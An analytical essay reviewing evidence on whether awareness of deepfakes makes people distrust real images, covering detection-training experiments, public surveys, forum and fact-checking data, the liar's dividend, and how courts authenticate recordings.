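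People also need to learn what real images look like, including the odd ones. In an experiment with 184 people, reported in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, those who received a short training session then scored 2.79 percentage points higher at telling generated faces from real ones than those who did not. They caught more generated faces but became worse at recognising real ones, so the small overall improvement came with a loss of trust in genuine photographs. The training for intelligence analysts did not clearly cause this shift, perhaps because it included flawed real photographs.

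Showing people real images isn't enough. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, the feedback group practised on five real and five generated images and did no better than people with no training. Ten images may have been too few, or people may have needed someone to explain what gave the fakes away. A course that combines specific tips with many examples of both kinds would probably work better than either alone, but would take longer.

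Studies of written misinformation show why researchers need to test people on true items too. Some of these studies try to "inoculate" people by teaching them the tricks used in misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, reports encouraging results. Inoculation reduced belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and increased belief in real information by 0.20.

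*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports less encouraging results for *Bad News*, a popular online game in which players learn about misinformation by producing it. Playing the game made people more likely to call social media posts false, but had little if any effect on how well they told true posts from false ones. A reanalysis of five earlier inoculation experiments, also described in the paper, reached a similar conclusion. One of those experiments had shown participants three true posts but left those posts out of its published results, which would have made greater suspicion of all posts look like a better ability to spot false ones.

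The two papers can both be right, since "inoculation" covers many kinds of training, and some may teach people more than others.

### How long the effects last

Researchers usually measured the effects of warnings immediately, and the few follow-ups suggest the effects fade. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the lower belief in false claims and the extra doubt about true ones. They did not repeat the survey in Poland or Hong Kong. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how long the effects of their warning lasted.

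The benefits of training seem to fade too. After two weeks, people who had seen the illustrated tips in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues caught 68% of fakes, compared with 64% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But each group had only about 130 people left by then, so the experiment could easily have missed a lasting improvement of a few points.

*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* cites earlier research in which brief tips for judging news helped people for several weeks. But in its own experiment, the tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer. People may remember a useful tip for longer than they stay suspicious after a warning, but these experiments differ too much to settle that.

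None of these studies shows lasting, general distrust. Most of the posts that Hoes and colleagues tested had no effect on trust in journalists, scientists, the government or other institutions, even on the same day. Weikmann and colleagues found a general drop in the credibility of media, but they compared answers only before and after the reveal, so they did not show that the drop lasted. Tulin and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings may already have made people suspicious, because even participants who watched no video leaned slightly towards calling news false, though this lean was small enough that it could have been chance.

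But these were mostly single warnings or short sessions, whereas news coverage of deepfakes goes on for years. Ternovski and colleagues point out that more exposure to warnings could produce more scepticism. A simple calculation shows how this could happen even though each warning wears off. Suppose that a warning raises doubt by an amount e, that a fraction r of the effect remains each day, and that the effects of separate warnings add up. Someone who sees one warning a day will eventually have a level of doubt, just after each warning, of

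e ÷ (1 − r)

If 70% of a warning's effect carries over from each day to the next, only about 8% is left after a week, which a follow-up survey would probably miss. But if the effects of repeated warnings accumulate, someone who sees one every day would end up with more than three times as much extra doubt as someone who has just seen a single warning. If they don't accumulate, daily warnings would only maintain the small amount of doubt that one warning causes. Either way, people who regularly read about deepfakes could remain suspicious for as long as the coverage continues, even if they would recover within about a week after it stopped.

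## Whether trust has fallen outside the laboratory

If years of news about deepfakes had made people lastingly suspicious, the change should show up in surveys and in how people treat real footage. One widely copied figure appears to show such a change. *We Don't Trust Anything We See Online Anymore. AI Did That* (Thornton, 2026) reports that trust in online visual media fell from 62% to 31% worldwide in two years, and attributes the figure to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford.

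There is no good reason to rely on this figure. Thornton does not give the study's title, its question or the countries it covered, and a web search found no Reuters Institute publication containing the figure. The article gives other dramatic numbers with similarly vague sources, such as a 340% rise in insurance claims with disputed photographs, attributed only to "insurance companies". The institute does have a 62% figure for 2026, but it measures concern about fakes, not trust.

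A genuine fall in trust could come partly from good judgement. If fakes grew from 5% to 30% of the images in a feed, a viewer who always spotted them would go from accepting 95% of images to 70%, without rejecting any real ones.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys tend to mix up people's worry about fakes, their confidence in spotting them, and their disbelief of real material. They collect plenty of data on the first two but very little on the third.

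Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that most Americans think it is important to be able to tell AI-generated content from human work, but few are confident they can. According to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, 76% of about 5,000 adults called this ability extremely or very important, and 12% were confident they had it. The journal's summary misreports the 76% as the share who want labels on AI content, which is not what Pew asked.

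Other polls found far more confidence. The polling company Verasight ran two in 2025, one of 1,509 American adults (*Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*) and one of 1,000 (*Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*). A CNET survey of American social media users falls between Pew's result and Verasight's (O'Rourke, 2026, *Can You Identify AI Content?*).

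| Survey | What people judged their ability to do | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Search Engine Journal | Tell whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or people | 12% |
| CNET, in O'Rourke | Tell real content from content that AI created or altered | 44% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Tell whether text, images or video came from AI | 57% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | Recognise AI-generated videos | 71% |

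The 14-percentage-point difference between the last two rows isn't good evidence that confidence rose in the intervening period of under four months, because the two Verasight polls asked different questions. The first asked about all kinds of content and offered four levels of confidence plus "not sure", while the second asked about video alone and offered five levels. Wording probably explains much of the gap with Pew too. Only 16% of people in the first Verasight poll were "very confident", and only 11% in the second were "completely confident". The totals are higher because they include people who were "somewhat confident".

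Wording may not explain everything, since The Nation (2026) reports that a majority in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could identify AI-generated images and videos. But this confidence is a poor measure of how much people doubt what they see. People who feel sure they can spot fakes may believe everything they don't recognize as fake, while people who have lost that confidence may start doubting real footage, or may stop asking whether footage is real and keep believing it.

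In the CNET survey, 72% of social media users said they took steps to check whether images or videos were genuine. The most common was looking more closely, for example at shadows, hands or skin (60% of users). A quarter searched for the image elsewhere, 5% used a detection tool, and another quarter did nothing to check.

These answers probably overstate how much people check, since only 2% of participants in the study that Geissler and colleagues cite examined images systematically without prompting. The two results are compatible, because someone who zooms in on one strange picture a month can truthfully tell a pollster that they check.

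To measure disbelief, researchers would have to show real recordings to comparable groups year after year and ask whether the recordings were real. None of these polls did this. The closest evidence comes from Kramer and colleagues, who reused a set of face photographs from an earlier experiment and found that people accepted slightly more of them as real the second time.

### A forum that grew more suspicious

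Some people who doubt a picture or clip now take it to Reddit forums dedicated to judging whether such things came from AI. In *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) interviews the computer scientist Jaron Mink, who analysed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two of these forums. The size of the forums shows that many people want help identifying AI content, but it doesn't measure how often the forums identify it correctly.

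Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared members' collective judgments with the correct answers for 285 posts on one forum, r/RealOrAI, from May 2025 to April 2026. Some people who post there already know whether their item is real or AI-generated and want to test the other members. After 12 hours, a bot summarizes the replies as a score from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI-generated). The bot also asks the poster privately for the correct answer and then publishes it.

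If any score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "AI", members wrongly called 55 of the 166 real items AI-generated (33%) and missed 24 of the 119 generated ones (20%). In signal detection terms, this gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a criterion of about +0.2, so the members leaned towards answering "fake". If half the items had been real, they would have answered "real" about 44% of the time, whereas viewers in the laboratory tests compared earlier did so 54% to 71% of the time.

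The members also became more suspicious over the year. The odds that they would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. At that rate, a group that mislabeled 25% of real items would mislabel about 45% six months later. The odds that they would catch a generated item rose at a similar rate, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance. Their overall accuracy did not clearly change.

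This is consistent with the members' threshold for belief rising while their discernment stayed the same. It is the best evidence from outside the laboratory that general doubt is growing, but it comes from an unusual group. People join r/RealOrAI to hunt for fakes, and more than 40% of the items in the comparison were fake, so suspicion made more sense there than in most feeds.

Posters also choose items they hope will fool people. If they got better at finding real photographs that look artificial, members would make more mistakes without becoming more suspicious. That alone would not explain why members caught more of the generated items, though posters may have been choosing those differently too. The comparison leaves out more than two-thirds of the test posts, because the poster never gave the answer or too few members replied in time. The average score for real items rose by an amount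 that could be due to chance, although the number of outright mistakes clearly rose.

Elmas also classified 10,745 comments in which members gave reasons. In about 53% of them, the member concluded that the item was AI-generated, and in 36%, that it was real. These shares may overstate members' suspicion, because the forum requires members to explain an answer of "AI" but not an answer of "real".

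Much of the doubt seems to come from how items look or sound. About 70% of the comments pointed to something visible or audible in the item, such as an odd hand or a strange background. Only 4% cited an outside source, such as a reverse image search, and 32% of those concluded that the item was AI-generated. Members who traced an item's origin were therefore more likely than others to decide that it was real. This may be partly because real items are easier to trace, and the forum discourages members from posting the answer when they find it.

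### Counting real footage that people call fake

Fact-checkers also see real footage that people have dismissed as fake, but it is hard to calculate from their records how often this happens. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which analyses disputed recordings. WITNESS (2026) reports that in a third of the cases the force receives, people deny that an event happened at all, which leaves human rights and humanitarian workers to prove that it did. After the floods in Valencia, for example, the Spanish Red Cross had to deal with claims that the disaster was AI-generated.

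A third is a large share, so the force regularly deals with denials of real events. But it sees only cases that somebody has found important and difficult enough to refer. The share therefore doesn't show how often people dispute real videos, which could be one in a hundred or one in a million, or whether anyone believes the denials.

A much larger collection of disputed posts comes from X, where users can write corrective notes on posts they consider misleading. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 of these notes about images and videos, written between January 2021 and January 2026. It uses keywords and an AI model to sort the posts by what was wrong with them.

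| Problem with the post | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic, but in a misleading context | 60% | 76% |
| Edited | 23% | 9% |
| AI-generated | 16% | 13% |

The number of notes about AI-generated posts has been rising, with jumps after popular image and video generators came out. Still, the most common problem is authentic pictures and clips with false descriptions, which a viewer who checks only whether a picture came from AI will miss.

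These figures don't measure how often people call accurate posts fake, because Chrysidis and colleagues collected only posts that a note's writer considered misleading. Some of the notes may themselves be false accusations. The ratings that other users gave the notes are more informative. X displays a note only when users who normally disagree with each other politically both find it helpful. Users agreed on whether at least one note was helpful for 36% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 30% of the miscaptioned ones. They also needed fewer notes to reach agreement on the AI-generated videos.

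People on opposite political sides can still sometimes agree about what is fake, and they apparently find it easier with AI-generated videos than with real videos shown out of context. However, a typical AI-generated video had been online for about 11 hours before anyone wrote a note on it, compared with 9 hours for a miscaptioned one.

### What it now takes to prove that a video is real

Visual investigators work out what happened from photographs, videos and satellite images, many of them posted by strangers. Several describe their work in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*. Imogen Piper of the *Washington Post* is less worried about exposing fakes than about "how we prove to people that something is real". Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, says his team now disbelieves what it finds online until it has gathered information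 from different sources, which it did not need to do when it started work on Syria in 2011.

AI is only one of the reasons investigators' work has become harder. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* used to have many clips of the same incident in Syria or Ukraine to check against each other. Far less material has come out of Gaza and Iran, partly, she thinks, because people who commit abuses have learned how much footage can endanger them. The satellite company Planet Labs also stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Fakes make this shortage worse because they increase investigators' need for independent footage.

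Investigators disagree about how much money the work now takes. Manisha Ganguly of *The Guardian* recalls needing little more than a laptop and a phone, but she now needs very expensive software. Henk van Ess, who trains investigators, was more encouraging to local newsrooms, telling Poynter (2026) that 60% to 70% of visual forensics is human work. Journalists at the *Minnesota Star Tribune* used techniques available in ordinary video-editing programs to help investigate shootings in Minneapolis. Ganguly and van Ess may both be right, since investigating a war in a closed country requires satellite images and investigating a street shooting may not. However, these are professionals' impressions, given without records of hours or budgets from before and after generated video became common.

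Malachy Browne, who helped found the visual investigations team at the *New York Times*, calls AI-generated material probably the biggest challenge in his field. He also worries, in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, that newsrooms, especially smaller ones, have less and less money for slow work. But AI has saved his team some labour. Early in the war in Gaza, a model searched satellite images for bomb craters. In areas that Israel had told civilians were safe, it found more than 500 that matched 2,000-pound bombs, and a reporter then checked every one.

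Specialists cannot always tell whether material is fake. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that its response force got no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons such as poor picture quality or detection software trained on unsuitable examples. Experienced newsrooms have also accepted fakes. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* gives the example of Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison in Iran, which it describes as fabricated footage of a real event. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is investigation using publicly available material.) Journalists often verify a clip by matching its buildings to a known place, but a generated clip of a real place can pass that test.

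Authentic footage can also fail to settle a question. After an explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza in October 2023, several newsrooms analysed the same bystander videos and reached different conclusions about who was responsible. The videos showed the fire and the damage but not the cause. If people trusted investigators less afterwards, they had a reason unrelated to AI.

### How much of what people watch is fake

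How much doubt is reasonable depends on how many fakes people see. Hany Farid puts the share of fakes in widely viewed content at half, which CBS News presents as an estimate rather than the result of a count. The figure is worth taking seriously as a specialist's judgement, but it shouldn't be used as a measurement.

A count would need a sample of what people view most, a rule for what is fake and a reliable way to apply that rule, all of which would be difficult to get. "Fake" might cover only clips that deceive people about real events, or it might also cover obviously generated cartoons, in which case a figure of half would be much less alarming. Farid himself warned in July 2026 that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). A count made with such tools could easily be too low.

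The notes on X offer a weak check on Farid's claim. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of flagged image posts as among all flagged image posts, so they made up very roughly a quarter of the most popular ones. For videos the factor was 1.25, which gives about one in six. The higher shares among popular posts support Farid's distinction between what is online and what people widely view. They can't confirm or refute his figure, because every post in the collection had already struck someone as misleading, and most popular posts on the internet never receive a note.

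If Farid is right, someone who knows nothing else about a popular clip should be only about 50% sure that it is real. If a survey found that people doubted half of what they see in popular feeds, their overall level of doubt would then be about right, although they might still be doubting real clips and believing fake ones.

### What a collapse would look like

One sign of epistemic collapse would be people accepting real recordings no more often than fakes, so that their judgments would not help tell the two apart. Even the suspicious members of r/RealOrAI are far from that point. They accepted 67% of real items and 20% of generated ones, so they were still 3.3 times as likely to accept a real item as a fake.

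Another sign would be that investigators could no longer establish what happened in disputed events, even with several independent recordings. They still can in some important cases. When a missile hit a school in Iran in February 2026, Browne's team worked out where several videos had been filmed and confirmed that the school and a military site next to it were struck in the first wave of attacks.

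Bystanders' footage can also still challenge an official account. After the shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the investigative group Bellingcat expected the US government to make false statements and published its own findings as it went. It synchronised videos of Pretti being disarmed and shot. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, says the results spread widely in online arguments and informed the questions journalists put to the White House. Journalists and many users still treated such recordings as evidence, though some people who saw them may not have been persuaded.

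This evidence therefore shows no collapse, but a smaller, unmeasured loss of belief could be under way. Verasight's November poll of 1,000 people had a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, so the margin for a change between two polls of that size would be about 4.5 points. If the share of Americans who believed a typical piece of real footage were falling by 2 points a year, pollsters who asked the right question every year would usually need at least three years to be confident of the decline.

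## How doubt helps people deny real recordings

Even a small loss of belief can help someone deny a genuine recording. In 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. They predicted that, as people learned how convincing fakes could be, some wrongdoers would escape blame by calling real recordings of themselves fake. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) quotes their remark that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. If so, the warning that made people doubt Mitt Romney's real video would also have helped him disown it, had he wanted to.

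A false denial can work by spreading uncertainty. In 2017, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people had to be patient. He could raise doubt without showing that any particular photograph was fake. A denial can also rally supporters against an accuser. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of him insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. He accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

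### When a denial should change a viewer's mind

A denial is evidence of innocence only if guilty people are less likely than innocent people to make it. In the bribery example, 100 genuine videos circulated alongside 9 fakes when faking was hard and 180 when it was easy. Suppose every politician in a fake video calls it fake. The table shows how sure a reasonable viewer should be that the bribe happened, depending on how many guilty politicians also call their videos fake.

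| Fakes alongside 100 genuine videos | After the video alone | After a denial, if half of the guilty deny | After a denial, if all of the guilty deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 92% | 85% | 92% |
| 180 | 36% | 22% | 36% |

If all guilty politicians deny real recordings, a denial doesn't help viewers judge whether a recording is real. A guilty politician is still much better off when fakes are common, but the benefit comes from the fakes other people have made. Denials should also become less persuasive as more guilty people make them.

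Real viewers may not reason like this. Someone who believes videos by default may not consider that a recording could be fake until a politician says so, and the denial then works as a warning. Other viewers may want to keep supporting the politician and welcome an excuse to do so. We would need experiments to find out how much these reactions matter.

### Denials of written reports and of videos

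Grohmann, Halle and Appel write in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that only one earlier series of experiments had tested whether such lies help the people who tell them. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran the five experiments in that series with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about one of four real incidents in which a politician, no longer in office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it was to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

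When participants had read about the incident, both versions of the denial raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no reply. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even people from the other party became less hostile, though on average they still opposed the politician.

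In two of the experiments, some participants watched a clip of the remark while others read a transcript. Among those who watched the clip, stressing uncertainty did not clearly help the politician. Blaming opponents did not clearly help either in February 2021, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

That single result could mean that denials of video were starting to work. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. But the second experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been more partisan, and it recruited participants through a different survey company.

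Video may also have looked stronger than it was because of how the researchers worded the denials. In the text version, the politician said the story was untrue. In the video version, the politician claimed the clip was a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. Participants may have found that harder to believe.

Liars may not gain much by claiming misinformation instead of simply denying the accusation. In another of the experiments, which used only text, a claim of misinformation won the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. It won only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and people accused of wrongdoing have always been able to say "I never said that". Plain denials may also have become more effective now that people are more suspicious of the news, but the experiment could not test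 this.

It is also uncertain whether the denials changed what people believed. Most of the experiments found no clear effect on belief, but their question about whether the story was true was rather vague. In the last experiment, participants judged whether the politician had "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% believed the politician had, compared with about 35% of those who saw a denial. Trust in the media was no lower after a denial than after silence, so there was no sign that one politician's lie made people doubt other news.

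### A deepfake claim compared with an apology

Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that denials of video don't work. Half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people find things more credible when they have seen them before. Deepfakes had also improved and received more news coverage since those experiments.

In an experiment in early 2024, 182 people, mostly students in Germany, each watched a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

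Participants rated the leadership ability of politicians who blamed a deepfake at about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for those who apologised. The difference is large, but it only shows that a politician accused of being drunk at work does better by lying than by admitting it and apologising. No participants saw a politician stay silent, so the experiment doesn't show whether lying is better than saying nothing. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno did compare lying with silence for video and mostly found that lying had no benefit, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

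The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. But that suspicion explained only about a sixth of the claim's advantage, or 0.20 of 1.22 points on the leadership scale. Even that share is uncertain, because people who already thought well of the politician may have been more willing to call the video fake. The rest could come from the damage an apology does, or from respect for a politician who fights back.

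Participants were suspicious of the video even when the politician apologized, which implied that it was real. They rated it on a scale from 1 (not technically manipulated) to 7 (technically manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. For one of the two politicians, those who had read the apology gave an average rating of 4.1. They had just read a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them suspect manipulation.

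False denials probably work better in these experiments than in real life. Participants saw the denial immediately after the evidence and gave their opinions straight away, usually without hearing from a journalist or an opponent. But the experiments took place before anyone could download a model that makes clips that pass as real, so a politician who calls a video fake today is more plausible than one who did so in 2021.

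### Real recordings that people disputed

The best-known case is from Gabon. Its president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When a video of his New Year address appeared, some of his opponents called it a deepfake, though nobody has shown that it was fake. On 7 January 2019, soldiers tried and failed to seize power.

The soldiers who attempted the coup complained that the address had strengthened doubts about whether Bongo was fit to govern, which someone could think while accepting that the video was real. Even so, people who write about deepfakes often say that the accusation that it was fake helped cause the coup attempt. The people who doubted the video also had reasons unrelated to AI, since they already distrusted the government and had not seen the president for weeks. This was not a liar's dividend in Chesney and Citron's sense, because Bongo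 wanted people to believe the recording, but it shows that doubt can also hurt someone who is telling the truth.

Diamantis and colleagues note that in August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the huge crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there, but we can't infer from that how many of his supporters believed it. Some may have wanted a reason to ignore pictures of an opponent's popularity, as we would expect if the claim worked by rallying them.

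A Canadian criminal case shows more clearly whether a denial was believed, because a judge had to rule on it. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, which an Ontario court decided in 2025. The court accepted that deepfake technology existed and was improving, but it rejected claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage, because nothing supported them.

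The three cases are too few and too different to show how often denials succeed. In Gabon, viewers had little other evidence. In the United States, there was plenty, but nobody had to examine it before taking a side. In Ontario, the court had to consider the rest of the evidence before it could decide.

### How courts decide whether a recording is genuine

In American federal courts, the side that wants to use a recording must first authenticate it by giving the judge enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what that side says it is. This is a low bar, and courts do not usually begin by looking for signs of AI. The jurors then decide how much the recording proves, and the other side can try to persuade them that it is unreliable.

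Diamantis and colleagues describe two main ways to authenticate a recording. In the first, a witness testifies that it accurately shows what they saw. This practice grew out of a comparison between photographs and paintings. In 1881, New York's highest court held that a photograph was like a skilled artist's portrait, and that jurors could use it if other testimony confirmed the likeness. In theory, the witness's testimony is the evidence, and the picture only illustrates it.

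The second way works when nobody saw the event. In a bank robbery case that a federal appeals court decided in 1976, the camera had started only after the bank's staff were locked in the vault, so none of them could say whether the film was accurate. Witnesses who had not been there explained how the film went into the camera, what set the camera off, who removed and kept the film, and how it was developed. The court accepted this as enough.

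Both methods depend on people who can answer questions about the recording. Rini valued recordings as a check on what people say, but courts also rely on witnesses to test whether a recording is real. A convincing fake is therefore less of a novelty in court than online. To use one in court, someone has to lie under oath or find a witness who has been fooled.

Diamantis and colleagues test this with what they call "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which no expert or software can tell from real recordings. They imagine a trial over a car crash. A woman filming her dog doing a trick accidentally caught the crash in the background. She testifies that the video is unaltered and lets the court inspect her phone, where the original is still stored.

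When a bystander testifies that she filmed a car crash, jurors can sensibly believe her video without being able to spot a fake. Anyone could have generated the same scene from a written description, but she does not know either driver and has no reason to fake a video and then lie about it under oath. The jurors would have much less reason to believe the video if one of the drivers had filmed it.

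American judges have mostly rejected the "deepfake defence", in which someone claims that a genuine recording is fake. An Illinois court refused in 2020 to treat all recordings as suspect just because new technology had made them easy to manipulate. A Virginia court ruled similarly in 2023, noting that nobody had produced evidence against the video. These rulings are consistent with the last column of the bribery table. A guilty person can call a recording fake as easily as an innocent person can, so the claim alone should not change anyone's mind.

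Judges can also stop lawyers from encouraging general doubt. In one federal case, a defendant named Peterson wanted to show jurors how easily someone could fake a text message, without connecting this to the messages in his own case. In 2019, an appeals court agreed with the trial judge's decision to exclude the demonstration, calling it an attempt to confuse the jury.

Jurors may still bring doubts with them from outside. Diamantis and colleagues are not worried, because jurors are supposed to use their experience of life. They think growing distrust of recordings would be "the system working as intended". That is reasonable if jurors' doubts match the real risk of fakes, but if their doubts are exaggerated, someone with a genuine video of an assault could lose their case. The danger is greatest in criminal trials, where a defendant needs only to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt.

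### The American rules in 2026

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules for federal courts, decided in May 2026 not to propose a new rule on deepfakes for now. It had found few examples of courts dealing with them. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, only 15 judges reported having dealt with the issue. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* says there were 931 judges in the survey, which would put the share below 2%.

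The committee has nevertheless drafted a rule, 901(c), that it could propose quickly if the problem grew. The draft has two steps:

1. The side that calls a recording fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI.
2. If it does so, the side that wants to use the recording must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

The first step protects genuine recordings, because a bare denial does not force anyone to prove that a video is real. The second makes it harder to use a fake, because it sets a higher standard than the ordinary one. Ordinarily, a witness who recognises the scene may be enough to get a video admitted. The committee warns in its notes on the draft that this usually would not be enough at the second step, because a witness can honestly mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

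The first step could be hard for someone who faces a perfect fake. An expert would find no flaws in it, and a poor defendant may not be able to pay an expert anyway. The draft does not require technical evidence, so a defendant could use records showing that they were somewhere else. But if the fake shows them at home alone, they may have no such records. Like a viewer deciding when to believe an image, the committee has to choose between accepting more fakes and rejecting more real recordings.

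The draft may never become a rule. The committee planned an October 2026 symposium on whether it was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their project on AI evidence.

Legal scholars disagree about how well existing evidence rules handle forgeries. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University thinks the rules mostly allow courts to deter and detect them, including AI-generated ones, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier are more doubtful. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they point out that the rules assume judges and jurors can tell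 genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work.

If jurors had to judge recordings just by looking at them, the quiz results would support Wang, Cerrone and Sevier. The video of the dog shows that jurors can sometimes rely on other evidence instead, but only if someone questions the recording and the court hears where it came from.

Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings, which led to a federal indictment for something that never happened. The government later dropped the case before trial without a public explanation. The fabrication came out in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. The public record contains no ruling on whether the recordings were authentic and no sign that a forensic examination exposed them.

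Nobody has established that AI produced those recordings, so the draft rule might not have applied to them. The case also makes the judges' survey less reassuring. Few judges report deepfakes, but they can report only the ones that somebody has noticed. Diamantis and colleagues make the same point about court records. In September 2024, they searched federal and state cases and found only 20 that mentioned deepfakes. In none of them had a court found that evidence on the record was a deepfake.

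### Whether the public could use the courts' methods

Diamantis and colleagues expect ordinary viewers to become more like good jurors. They compare deepfakes to internet trolls, who exploited people's habit of believing strangers until readers learned that seeing a claim online was little reason to accept it. They think viewers will likewise learn to ask who posted a video, what that person wants and whether other sources confirm it. But they offer no measurements of how well readers learned to doubt what strangers wrote online.

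Jurors also have a lot of help in judging whether a recording is real. The side presenting it has to find the person who made it or someone who knows its history, and the other side has a strong reason to look for problems. Both sides can question witnesses, who risk prosecution if they lie, although prosecutions for perjury are rare. The jurors may spend days on a case and must try to reach a verdict. Someone scrolling through videos has a few seconds and can decide that nobody knows what is true, which may be enough for a politician who wants to avoid blame.

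Viewers could still adopt the courts' rule that a denial without evidence proves nothing. According to Lee, the Canadian Judicial Council recommends a version of this rule in which judges should not accept that evidence is synthetic just because the technology exists, but should also not dismiss the claim without considering it. They should decide by looking at the rest of the evidence.

Journalists can do much of this work for their readers. When a politician calls a video fake, a reporter can ask which part is false, where the politician was at the time and whether anyone else was there. The reporter can publish the answers alongside the denial, and explain who filmed the video and how the newsroom obtained it. In one of the experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, a denial raised a politician's support by 0.08 standard deviations, and the gain disappeared when a fact-check rejecting the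 denial followed it. This is only weak evidence for the approach, because the gain was so small to begin with.

Journalists would often be late, though, because a politician can deny a video within minutes of its release, while an investigator may need days to check it. In court, by contrast, the draft rule would require a side that planned to call a recording fake to give notice before the trial, so that the other side had time to respond.

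Courts can also undo what someone gained by lying, while elections are rarely rerun because a candidate lied about a video. In a New York case against the city of Troy, a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but in 2021 a federal court overturned the judgment because of what the lawyer had said.

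## Whether disbelieving a fake removes its harm

The doubt that helps a politician deny a genuine recording could also protect people who appear in fakes. If a fake hurts someone only because viewers believe it, that person has less to fear as viewers become more sceptical. Philosophers have made this argument mainly about sexual deepfakes, which depict celebrities and private individuals without their consent.

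### Why sexual deepfakes might lose their power

Viola and Voto (2023), in *Designed to abuse?*, defend what they call "qualified optimism" about these images. As Cavedon-Taylor sets it out, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sexual deepfakes made without consent attract viewers, and hurt the people they depict, largely because photographs and videos have a special standing.
2. As deepfakes spread and more people know about them, photographs and videos will gradually lose that standing.
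3. In the long run, the spread of sexual deepfakes will therefore make them less attractive and less harmful.

Photographs have this standing partly because viewers treat them as evidence and partly because they affect viewers emotionally. A photograph can seem to put viewers in contact with the person in it, so it can shock, arouse or embarrass them in ways that a drawing rarely does. Viola and Voto are more confident that photographs will lose their value as evidence than that they will lose this emotional power. They accept that the change could take a long time, but suspect that younger people are already becoming more detached. They think distrust will discourage people from spreading fakes, as in the argument from animal mimicry, but also that each fake will do less harm.

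Matthew Crippen, another philosopher in Cavedon-Taylor's survey, similarly expects deepfakes to provoke less visceral reactions as people get used to them and stop treating them as direct views of the world. He thinks some deepfakes offend people because they seem to show the person directly. Most people would take a nude statue of an American president as satire, but a deepfake of the same scene would probably provoke a more visceral reaction, as deepfakes of Taylor Swift did in early 2024.

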